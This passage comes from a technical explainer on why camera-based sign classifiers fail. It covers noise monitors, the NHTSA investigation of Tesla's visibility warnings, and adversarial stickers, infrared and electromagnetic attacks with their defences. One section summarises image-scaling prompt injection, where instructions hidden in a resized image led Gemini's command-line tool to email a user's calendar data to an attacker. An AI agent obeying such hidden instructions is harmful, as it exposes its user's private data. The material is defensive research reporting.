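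But the errors are not independent. If a gravel road looks like noise in one frame, it will probably look like noise in the next. Suppose that after each false alarm the chance of another in the next frame is 80 percent. The probability of three in a row is then 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64 percent, thousands of times higher than if the errors were independent. Even if the monitor still caught 95 percent of the unusable groups, only 13 percent of its alarms would be correct, barely better than with single frames.

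Frames a second apart are more useful than consecutive ones because the car has moved 15 metres between them and may have left the gravel behind. Adding a measurement that fails for different reasons also helps. For example, the camera's gain setting depends on the light, not on the texture of the road.

Successive frames can also reveal errors directly. Ferreira and colleagues mention a check for objects that flicker in and out of view, which real objects rarely do. This check would catch a label that alternates between "stop" and "yield", but it would miss the error if noise pushed the classifier towards "yield" in every frame.

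### Tesla's visibility warnings

US regulators are investigating a Tesla system that may have failed too often to warn that camera visibility was poor. Tesla developed this degradation detection system when it began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It is part of what Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance feature that requires a person to supervise it.

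NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. The engineering analysis that followed in March 2026 covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those crashes, warnings about glare and airborne dust came late or not at all. The agency found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

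The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for other crashes, so NHTSA suspects that there were more.

NHTSA next asked about the trade-off between false alarms and misses shown in the base-rate example. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, it requested the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detector, along with the thresholds. It also asked about any change meant to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether the change had led to more misses. Another question was about a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded"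 alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which makes false alerts easier to tolerate but correct ones easier to overlook.

Tesla says the driver remains responsible. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that the company has said FSD requires "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The company has been bolder in its public messages than in its warnings to drivers. NHTSA asked it to justify a post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and another by its chief executive, Elon Musk, saying that it "can operate in all conditions".

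Outsiders can't check much of this. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that publishing the answers it had marked confidential would help competitors, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September 2026 to answer eight of the July requests. The case was still open in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

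NHTSA is still investigating and has not concluded that the cars have a defect. The case also doesn't establish how training data contributed to the crashes. The agency has asked how many pictures of fog, glare and dust were in the detector's training and test sets, which suggests that it considers the question open. NHTSA learned of the nine cases because cars crashed, so these cases can't show how often the detector gave a timely warning.

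The case also differs from the noisy stop sign because the investigation probably doesn't cover ordinary noise at dusk. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear, and it gives darkness as an example of a condition that headlights may clear.

### Rejected eye scans in Thailand

A monitor caused problems in Thai clinics by rejecting too many pictures. Google had developed a classifier to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports observations of its use at 11 clinics. Nurses took the photographs, and the system did not grade any that fell below its quality standard.

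In the first six months, the system refused about 21 percent of 1,838 images. Retinal photographs come out best in a dark room, where the pupils widen, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Nurses were frustrated when the system refused a picture with a slight blur or a dark patch, especially if they could see signs of disease in it. They could retake the picture, but that took time while other patients waited.

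The developers had good reason to set a strict standard, since a wrong "healthy" result could lead to a patient losing their sight. But under the original study rules, a patient whose picture the system couldn't grade was referred to an eye specialist, which could mean a long trip and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes. The team later changed the rules so that specialists first reviewed these pictures together with the patient's records.

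The study doesn't show how many of the refused pictures the classifier would have misread, so we can't count all the refusals as false alarms. The threshold suited carefully taken photographs, which the clinics could not reliably produce. Testing the classifier's accuracy on the accepted pictures would not have revealed this problem. Before installing such a system, a team also needs to know what share of ordinary pictures it will refuse and who will deal with the refused ones.

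### After the alarm

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the response to each alarm. The monitor in the base-rate example gives about 10.5 false alarms for each correct one, so responding to every alarm is justified only if the benefit of one correct response outweighs the harm of 10.5 unnecessary ones. Easing off the accelerator might meet that test, but hard braking in traffic would not, nor would sending ten healthy patients to a distant hospital.

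Slowing down also gives the other responses more time to work, provided the alarm comes early enough to act on. A car at 54 km/h that is 50 metres from a stop sign can stop by braking steadily at 2.25 m/s², which is fairly gentle. If it starts braking two seconds later, it has 20 metres left and must brake hard, at 5.6 m/s².

Handing over to the driver takes part of that time, and it works only if the driver is paying attention. CNA reported in September 2026 that a member of Congress had cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas. Tesla checks the driver's attention with a cabin camera, but Digital Trends notes that, according to the owner's manual, this check doesn't work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. The car may therefore be least able to check the driver's attention at dusk or in glare, when the driver is most likely to have to take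 over.

Retaking the picture helps only if the conditions or camera settings change. A nurse can darken the room or ask the patient to hold still. A car already takes a new picture every thirtieth of a second, but the next one is about as noisy. Waiting until the car is closer is more useful, because the sign then covers more pixels. A longer exposure can also help, as long as motion blur stays small.

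The remaining option is to use another source of information, such as radar. Musk said Tesla turned off radar because "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. That could be true on a clear day, when the camera is the better sensor and radar is usually wrong if the two disagree. In fog or glare, the camera gets worse but radar is barely affected, so a car with both could give radar more weight whenever the monitor sounds an alarm. NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

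Radar can detect a stopped lorry that glare hides from the camera, but it can't read the word on a sign. For the noisy stop sign, a map of known signs would be the better backup, as long as it is up to date. If road workers had put up a temporary sign that morning, the map would not help, and the car would have to slow down until its camera could read the sign or a driver took over.

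## Attacks that act through the scene, the camera or the image conversion

Conditions such as dusk occur naturally, but an attacker can also look for an input condition that the classifier's builders never tested and create it deliberately. The crudest attacks only degrade the image. For example, someone who shines a bright lamp into a camera will probably cause errors but can't choose which ones.

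To make the classifier give a particular wrong answer t, such as "yield", an attacker optimises the picture to lower −log p_t, much as training optimises the network's parameters to lower −log p_y. Researchers call this a targeted attack and count it as a success only if the classifier answers t. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, so its success rate is usually higher.

### Stickers on a stop sign

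An attacker who can edit an image file may need to change each pixel by only one brightness level. On the street such faint changes would vanish in the camera's noise, and the altered sign also has to work from many distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore used black and white stickers that a passer-by might take for graffiti. They chose the pattern that gave the lowest value of

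average over many views of −log p_t(view of the sign with the stickers)

The views included real photographs from different positions as well as digital changes in brightness and cropping. Further terms kept the pattern small and limited it to printable colours.

The main target was a small network that sorted US road signs into 17 classes with 91 percent accuracy. It classified a real stop sign with stickers on it as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 laboratory pictures, taken from 1.5 to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. It made the same error in 84.8 percent of the frames sampled from a phone video, filmed from a car approaching at up to 32 km/h. Without the stickers, it classified the sign correctly in every frame. A second network, trained mostly on German signs, classified the stickered sign as "Speed Limit 80" in 80 percent of the laboratory pictures and misclassified it in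 87.5 percent of the video frames.

The 100 percent figure comes from only 15 pictures. An attack that worked on 82 percent of such pictures would succeed on all 15 about one time in twenty. The conditions also favoured the attack, because the attacker knew the network's parameters and the researchers cropped every picture by hand. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped more loosely, the first network gave the chosen answer 70 percent of the time and some wrong answer 90 percent of the time, which is the more important figure for a stop sign.

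The attack violates the assumption that marks a driver would ignore also have little effect on the classifier. Later work has tried less conspicuous patterns, such as the patches along a sign's edge described in *The Outline of Deception* (2025). The researchers printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from various distances and angles, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to full-size signs.

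### The dispute over detectors

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected to an early version of the sticker study within months, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the study's published pictures and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues gave no rates because they thought the result too clear to need statistics.

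Detectors are probably harder to fool than the classifiers in the sticker study, which received crops of 32 by 32 pixels with the sign always in the same place and at the same size. A detector has to find the sign in a whole frame, and its boxes are never exact, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. It also works with more pixels and can use the sign's surroundings.

The on-board system described at the start has a detector that passes crops to a separate ResNet-50, and other systems do the same. Lu and colleagues therefore went too far when they argued that an attack on a sign classifier is of no interest in itself because no application has to classify close crops. Their experiment showed that patterns optimised against other networks didn't transfer to detectors. It left open whether someone could make a pattern for a detector. They acknowledged this, but pointed out that nobody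 had yet done it.

*Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) replied two months later, announcing a pattern made for YOLO. The full tests followed in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). YOLO v2 divides a frame into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, so a stop sign could be detected in any of 1,805 boxes. The attack lowers the highest stop-sign probability among them. Once that is below the detection threshold, the detector reports no stop sign. The researchers also varied the sign's size and position while optimising the pattern, which dealt with the problem of shifting boxes.

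The table gives the percentage of video frames in which each detector failed to recognise the sign, at distances of up to about 9 metres. The posters covered the whole sign.

| Detector and alteration | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, stickers | 85.0 | 63.5 |
| YOLO v2, poster | 85.6 | 72.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, poster made for YOLO v2 | 85.9 | 40.2 |

Lu and colleagues were right about the first patterns, but detectors are vulnerable to patterns designed to fool them. The last row shows that a pattern can also work on a detector it wasn't made for, although much less reliably outdoors. YOLO missed the sign in 63.5 percent of the outdoor frames but found it in the rest, and the dispute did not settle whether that is enough to make a car drive through.

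### Light that people cannot see

An attacker can also tamper with the camera instead of the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker on the camera that alters the picture of every object in view. This breaks the assumption that the lens passes on the scene unchanged, but the attacker needs access to the car.

Light can reach the camera from a distance, and some of it is invisible to people. In a review, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two weaknesses of sensors. A sensor may respond to the right kind of signal outside the intended range, or to the wrong kind of signal altogether. Infrared light is an example of the first, because the silicon in a camera sensor responds to wavelengths slightly longer than people can see. Many cameras have a filter that blocks infrared, but a carmaker may leave it out so that the camera works better at night.

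In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used such a camera to test an attack on sign classification. They placed a spinning infrared display in front of a sign. The display looks almost transparent to a person, but the camera records a bright disc or part of one. The exposure has to last at least one rotation, so the attack fails in bright daylight, when exposures are short. It works in dim conditions, which also make ordinary pictures noisy.

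This attack breaks the assumption that the camera records roughly what a driver would see. The table shows the percentage of video frames in which the largest display, showing a full disc, made each model misread a stop sign in dim indoor light.

| Model | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt, small | 41 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt, base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
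| YOLO11 (detector) | 0 | 44 | 100 | 100 |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, display in an arbitrary position | 1 | 5 | 86 | 100 |

The first three models were trained on German signs. Each figure comes from a 30-second video of a fixed scene, so its many frames are little more than one test. With the infrared lights off, these models read nearly all the pictures correctly, which rules out the display's blades as the cause of the errors.

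Kühr and colleagues used a simulation to choose where on the sign to put the disc, but they did not choose which wrong label the classifier would give. The usual wrong label was "no vehicles", which in Germany is a blank white disc with a red border. A bright disc on a red stop sign looks rather like that. At 15 metres or more, the disc's position hardly mattered for ResNet-50 (last row of the table). The attack is therefore closer to covering part of the sign than to the finely tuned patterns of Eykholt and colleagues, and a white card in the same place might work as well. The disc's advantages over a card are that people can't see it and that the attacker can switch it on for one particular car.

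The researchers also drove a camera towards a speed-limit sign at up to 10 km/h in an indoor car park. Over five runs with a smaller display, seven networks misread between 23 and 98 percent of the frames. No test used a car's complete recognition system.

With an infrared filter on the camera, two classifiers that had misread every picture in the test misread none. But the filter reduces the light the camera collects at night, and fitting filters to cars already on the road may be impractical, so Kühr and colleagues also tried software that checks for the magenta fringe their sensor records around bright infrared sources. It detected between 55 and 99 percent of the attacked pictures, depending on the test, and raised two false alarms on about 27,000 normal ones, which is one every 7.5 minutes at 30 frames a second. Real roads might produce more, because they contain many bright lights that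 the test scenes lacked, and the colour of the fringe differs between sensors.

An attacker can also use visible light to exploit the assumption that all parts of a frame show the same moment. Most camera sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of pixels one after another. A flashing light therefore brightens some rows and not others, and the camera records stripes where a person may notice a steady glow or a flicker. If the light is coloured, the stripes could change the apparent colour of a traffic light. Researchers have attacked traffic-light recognition this way by aiming lasers at cameras, but an attacker has to keep the beam on the camera, which is difficult when the car is moving.

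### Interference in the sensor's electronics

Electromagnetic interference belongs to the second group in Xiao and colleagues' review, since a camera isn't meant to respond to radio waves. The wires between the sensor and the processor can act as antennas, and a strong enough signal changes the pixel values as they travel along the wires. Later software accepts the altered values because they arrive in the right format.

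How much control electromagnetic interference gives an attacker depends on the sensor. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers could insert chosen patterns into pictures from CCD sensors, now found mainly in scientific and industrial cameras. CMOS sensors, which most cameras use, are harder to control. Interference usually adds coloured stripes to their pictures, so attacks on them mostly degrade the picture.

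Zhang and colleagues produced translucent rainbow bands in images from a CMOS sensor and measured their effect on six object detectors. The camera filmed 93 street scenes shown on a screen, with the antenna a few centimetres from the camera's cable. The table gives recall, the percentage of real objects that a detector found, for four of the six detectors.

| Detector | Without interference | With interference |
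|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 71.9 | 51.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 75.0 | 55.5 |
| DETR | 74.5 | 70.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.2 | 73.5 |

The two YOLO models lost about 20 points, but Faster R-CNN lost less than one. YOLOv8 reported fewer objects, but its precision, the share of those reports that were right, rose from 73.6 to 81.0 percent. A team that watched only for false detections would therefore have thought the interference harmless.

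*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to detect such interference with pixels that many sensors already contain. Manufacturers cover some pixels to measure the sensor's output in darkness. Interference still reaches these pixels even though light from the scene can't. In the paper, the standard deviation of their values averaged 1.5 without an attack and 40 with one. The detector raises an alarm when the standard deviation exceeds a threshold. Because the covered pixels' values don't depend on the scene, gravel and leaves can't cause false alarms as they can with an ordinary noise monitor.

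Across four sensors, the detector's AUC was between 0.980 and 0.996. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. With the threshold set so that the miss rate equaled the false alarm rate, both were between 0.9 and 4.2 percent. The check took about a seventh of a millisecond per frame on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

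Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attack on a sensor with a 2.7 percent error rate would have only a 0.027³⁰ chance, or practically zero, of going unnoticed for 30 frames in a row. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is unlikely, because steady interference that is too weak to trigger the alarm in one frame will probably be too weak in the next. The same error rate would mean a false alarm every 1.2 seconds at 30 frames a second. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, and the attacks it missed would mostly be weak ones, which tend to do the least damage.

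The researchers ran the experiment only in a laboratory, with the antenna no more than 20 centimetres away. At 20 centimetres the interference no longer had a visible effect. Commercial sensors don't usually give users access to their covered pixels, so the researchers imitated them by covering ordinary ones. They argue that distance makes no difference to the detector, since any interference strong enough to alter the picture should also reach the covered pixels. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it on a car. The detector also can't help against stickers or infrared light, because they don't change the covered pixels.

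### Pictures that change when software resizes them

Finally, an attacker can target the software that converts a picture for the model. When plain bilinear resizing shrinks a picture to an eighth of its width and height, it uses only 4 of every 64 pixels. An attacker who edits the file can put a second picture into those 4 pixels and leave the other 60 unchanged. A person viewing the full-size file sees the original picture with some faint speckles, but the model receives the second one. If the software averaged all 64 pixels instead, changing 4 of them from black to white would raise the result by only 6 percent of the full range, and the hidden picture would be very faint.

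Early attacks of this kind targeted classifiers with a fixed input size. They could cause wrong answers. They could also corrupt a training set, because someone checking the full-size pictures would find nothing wrong with the labels. Quiring and colleagues analysed the attacks and proposed a defence specific to resizing.

Newer models accept more sizes, but the software around them often still shrinks large pictures. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reports successful attacks on several products that used Google's Gemini models, on Google Assistant on an Android phone and on Genspark, an AI agent. The hidden picture contained written instructions. In one demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini's command-line program, which then sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. The attack relied on both the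 resizing and the program's permission to use connected services without asking the user.

These attacks break the assumption that the user and the model receive the same picture. In Google's Vertex AI Studio, the user saw the full-size picture while the model received the small one. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, but in a later study, *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with a program that kept adjusting the picture according to the model's answers. It succeeded in 84.5 percent of attempts, compared with 32.1 percent for pictures fixed in advance.

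A success rate can be misleading if the model could already read the instruction in the full-size picture. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the instruction must be missing from the model's response to the original picture and present in its response to the resized one.

Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least to show users exactly what the model will receive. It doesn't recommend relying on a safer resizing method, since attackers can adapt to several of them. Its strongest recommendation is that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action unless the user confirms it, which would also stop attacks that don't involve resizing.

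Resizing attacks mainly threaten systems that accept files from strangers. An attack through a road sign would be much harder because the attacker would have to control particular pixels in the camera's frame. The sign's position in the frame changes as the car moves, and the lens and the image signal processor blend neighbouring pixels.

### Tests on commercial cars

Most of the attacks on signs were tested on research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently misled the sign recognition of one commercial car in real driving. A broader test suggests this result was not typical.

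*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three published attacks, all meant to hide a sign from the car, on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised the patterns against two public detectors and hoped the patterns would also work on the cars. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times in bright sunshine at 8 km/h.

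In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers for patterns transferred to other models. The other two combinations, one of which used the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, worked every time. Both were on the stop-sign function of the same car, so the overall rate understates the risk to that car.

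Wang and colleagues found one possible reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. If the attack works 63.5 percent of the time, as the outdoor stickers did against YOLO, and the car has ten independent chances, the probability that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.635¹⁰, or about 1 percent. An attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once, because the car can then keep the sign in memory. If it works 10 percent of the time, the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten independent chances is 65 percent.

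Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car whose stop-sign function failed was one of those that stored stop signs in memory. The other car that recognises stop signs kept them for less than 20 seconds, yet no attack worked on it. Its network may have differed too much from the public detectors.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. They had to rebuild the attacks from the published descriptions. Their versions did about as well as the originals or better in the original test conditions, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the failures.

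An attack that succeeds against one component, for example by making the detector miss a sign, does not guarantee a crash or other harm to the whole vehicle. A 2025 review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, also titled *SoK*, examined 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, drones and ground robots. It traces each error from the sensor through detection, tracking, prediction and planning to the vehicle's movement, and notes the conditions under which the error passes each stage. If a car combines several sensors, for instance, the false signal has to outweigh the correct ones.

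Later stages can also make an error worse. The review gives the example of an attack on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It is difficult to make modern lidar detect a false obstacle close enough to cause sudden braking. But a false vehicle further away may be enough if it appears to move, because the car's software may predict a collision and brake. Tracking can also carry an error through the frames where an attack fails, if the attack works in most of the others.

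The review covers only vehicles with separate modules for these stages, so its conclusions may not hold for those in which one network turns camera images into driving decisions.

### Would it be easier to remove the sign?

Anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could unscrew it or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of neural networks and works on every make of car and on human drivers. Since the published attacks rarely worked on commercial cars, this is a strong argument against treating stickers as a major threat to road safety.

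The argument that an attacker could simply remove the sign is weaker for attacks that people don't notice. Drivers soon report a missing sign, but a sign with a few stickers or an inactive infrared display may stay up for weeks. An attacker could also use the display against only one chosen car. To make a car detect a false sign, an attacker could instead put up a convincing fake, which would also mislead people but would be easier to spot.

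The argument hardly applies to resizing attacks, because the attacker doesn't have to go anywhere and can send the same file to thousands of people at almost no cost. These attacks have also worked on products in everyday use, which makes them a more pressing problem than altered road signs. For the stop sign, dusk is a more common danger than an attack, because it affects every sign each evening without anyone planning it.

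## Repairing the mismatch in the model or the camera

The most direct repair for a classifier that fails on noisy images of stop signs is to train it on such images. A team that can't retrain the classifier can adjust it during use, clean the images before classifying them, or change the camera. Each repair has worked in some experiments and failed in others, often because the test conditions differed from those the engineers had prepared for.

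### Training with added noise

The usual procedure needs no new photographs. For each training picture x, the software draws an independent Gaussian random number for every pixel value, adds it, clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 and keeps the label. Training then lowers the average of

−log p_y(clip(x + ε))

where ε is the noise, drawn afresh each time the picture comes up. The team has to choose σ and the share of pictures that get noise. Ford and colleagues drew a new σ between 0 and an upper limit for each picture.

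An early result suggested that such training helps only against the exact noise used. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of ResNet-50, each on a different distortion, to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories. Each copy beat human viewers, who saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, on the distortion it was trained on. But the copy trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored about 6 percent, near chance, on uniform noise, which looks much the same to a person but shifts each pixel by a random amount between two limits.

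Training on more kinds of distortion didn't solve the problem. One network learned to handle eight distortions well, but it was only 11 to 14 percent accurate on a type of noise it hadn't been trained on. A network trained on that noise scored over 70 percent.

Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues found much better transfer in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020). They took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean pictures and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half the pictures in each batch. The retrained network beat almost all earlier methods on ImageNet-C, where most of the corruptions are not noise. The choice of σ was crucial, and one fixed value worked better than a mixture.

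Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 experiments used far stronger noise. Very strong noise hides most of a picture, so a network may learn tricks that work only for that noise. Moderate noise leaves most features usable and may teach the network more generally to ignore small variations. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The pictures with uniform noise in the 2018 test were also grey and had only 30 percent of their normal contrast, so noise was not the only change.

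Ford and colleagues also found transfer between noise types. They trained an Inception v3 network with Gaussian noise only and tested it on other corruptions added in memory. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five severities. Impulse noise is similar to salt-and-pepper noise.

| Corruption | Trained without noise | Trained with noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 | +28.8 |
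| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 | +28.4 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 | +13.0 |
| Pixelation | 42.8 | 51.8 | +9.0 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 | +3.1 |
| Brightness | 68.6 | 68.8 | +0.2 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 | −6.0 |
| Low contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | −6.2 |

The last two rows show the drawback of training with noise. Noise hides fine detail, so a network trained on it probably relies more on coarse differences in brightness, which fog and low contrast weaken. Noise, low contrast and fog can occur together at dusk. A team that trains with noise therefore has to test the classifier in fog as well, and probably has to add foggy pictures to the training set.

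Training on adversarial examples has a similar drawback. On CIFAR-10, it helped with noise and blur but reduced accuracy on images with the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7 to 55.3 percent.

Independent Gaussian noise is also a poor match for the noise an ISP leaves in a finished picture. Rusak and colleagues tried to cover more kinds of noise by training a second, small network to generate it. The generator learns to turn random numbers into the noise that most increases the classifier's penalty, within a fixed total strength, and the two networks take turns training. Half of each batch stays clean, 30 percent gets noise from the current generator, and 20 percent gets noise from earlier versions so that the classifier stays robust to them. This improved robustness further. When the generator could also correlate noise across 3 by 3 pixels, the classifier got better at recognising objects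 in snow.

An ISP can leave noise that is correlated over wider areas than that. If the team knows the camera, it can add calibrated noise to raw images and run them through the camera's own ISP, which should give a closer match than any noise added after processing.

### Two studies of retraining on road signs

Temel and colleagues tried to repair their seven simple sign classifiers by adding corrupted copies of the training pictures to the training set. They took the 20 largest pictures of each of the 14 signs, made 11 copies of each picture, one per corruption, and added these 3,080 copies to the 7,292 clean pictures. Average accuracy on corrupted test pictures fell by 0.45 percent.

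They had more success with 3,080 pictures of signs in a simulated city, which had the same 11 corruptions but all showed different views. Accuracy rose in 72 of the 84 combinations of classifier and corruption. The average gain was 1.2 percent for noise and 4.0 percent for Gaussian blur. Accuracy in haze rose by 2.2 percent even though none of the added pictures contained haze. (Mirroring the training pictures, a common way to get more of them, lowered accuracy by 6.8 percent. A mirrored "no left turn" sign looks like "no right turn".)

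Training on corrupted copies worked much better in the 2023 study by Atif. The team applied all 103 variants of its 13 simulated camera failures to every training picture and retrained the three networks on these copies. Before retraining, InceptionV3 did no better than guessing on German signs once the noise passed a moderate level. After retraining, the networks' accuracy stayed above 90 percent at noise levels well beyond that. Errors on clean pictures also fell, from 82 to 0 among 12,570 German signs and from 46 to 9 among 1,159 Italian ones.

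The team also retrained one network on a single failure at a time. For 12 of the 13 failures, training on that same failure worked best. Adding copies with simulated dirt on the lens, for example, raised the lowest accuracy on dirty pictures from 74 to 96 percent. Training on some failures also helped in other conditions. Adding copies with a broken lens raised accuracy on clean pictures by 3.2 points.

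Why did corrupted copies help in one study and not in the other? Temel and colleagues suggest that theirs added little because the classifiers had already trained on the originals. That can't be the whole reason, since the copies in the 2023 study also came from pictures in the training set. The following differences seem more important, although neither study tested them separately:

- Temel and colleagues corrupted only 280 of their 7,292 pictures, all of them large. The 2023 study corrupted every picture, including the small ones.
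- The 2023 networks had already learned general features from ImageNet. Temel and colleagues used linear classifiers, support vector machines and a network with two convolutional layers, which may have had too little capacity to learn many corruptions at once.
- With 104 versions of each picture and the same number of passes through the data, the 2023 networks received about 104 times as many updates as the networks they were compared with. Longer training alone could explain part of the gain on clean pictures.

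The 2023 test was also easier because the training and test pictures had the same failures at the same settings, including the same 36 images of dirt. It shows that retraining works well against damage a team can predict, but not how well the networks would perform with a new kind of dirt.

Retraining looks like a better repair for the stop sign than combining three frames, which in the group's earlier work did not significantly help with noise.

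### Adapting the network in use

Retraining needs labelled pictures and a new round of testing. A car can also adapt its network without labels by updating the averages stored in the batch normalisation layers, as in the ImageNet-C experiment described earlier. The software computes each feature map's mean over the n most recent pictures and blends it with the stored mean:

new mean = (m · μ_stored + n · μ_recent) / (m + n)

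Engineers choose m, the weight of the stored mean, and weight the stored variance the same way. A large m limits the effect of chance variation in a small batch, but it also slows adaptation.

The method works poorly when a batch mixes clean and noisy pictures, as it would for a car passing in and out of street lighting. In the earlier example, noise raised a feature map's mean from 0.10 to 0.24, which moved its centre after normalisation from 0 to 0.7. If half the batch is noisy, the recent mean is 0.17, so the noisy pictures are centred at 0.35 and the clean ones at −0.35. This halves the shift for the noisy pictures but introduces a shift of the same size in the clean ones.

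Consecutive video frames cause a different problem because they show nearly the same scene. If a feature map responds strongly to red octagons and all the recent frames contain a stop sign, the map's mean over those frames is high, and subtracting it removes the evidence of the stop sign.

Some methods also train the network while it is in use. One, called TENT, adjusts the scale and offset in each normalisation layer to make the network's answers more confident. This is risky when noise makes the network confidently wrong, because TENT will push it further towards the wrong answer. Another approach, usually called test-time training, keeps training the network on a second task that needs no labels, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated.

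Baek and colleagues tested three such methods on photographs from a real camera with auto exposure. ImageNet-ES contains photographs of pictures on a screen, and ImageNet-ES Diverse contains photographs of printed pictures in more varied light. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network and test | No adaptation | Recent statistics only | Blended statistics | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-ES | 39.2 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
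| ResNet-18, Diverse | 13.1 | 15.8 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet-ES | 42.6 | 31.9 | 41.7 | 42.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, Diverse | 19.9 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 15.6 |

Adaptation helped only ResNet-18 on the printed pictures, where accuracy still stayed at or below 20 percent. In the other three rows it had no effect or lowered accuracy. Adaptation probably worked better on ImageNet-C because each test there applied one corruption at one strength, so a single set of new statistics could suit the whole batch. Badly exposed photographs vary more, and some have lost detail that no change to the network can restore.

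In a car, it would be safer to compute the statistics in advance, from thousands of unlabelled dusk frames on many roads, and switch to them when the camera's gain is high. This avoids small, repetitive batches, and the team can test the adapted network before anyone drives with it.

Adapting vision-language models after the picture is taken has also had limited success on these benchmarks. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods for CLIP, most of which adjust its text prompt or combine its answers to altered copies of the picture. On auto-exposure pictures, the best of them raised accuracy from 49.0 to 58.2 percent on ImageNet-ES and from 37.7 to 41.7 percent on Diverse. Adding copies with altered brightness and colour to imitate other exposures, which cannot restore light the camera didn't capture, usually lowered the scores.

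### Cleaning the picture first

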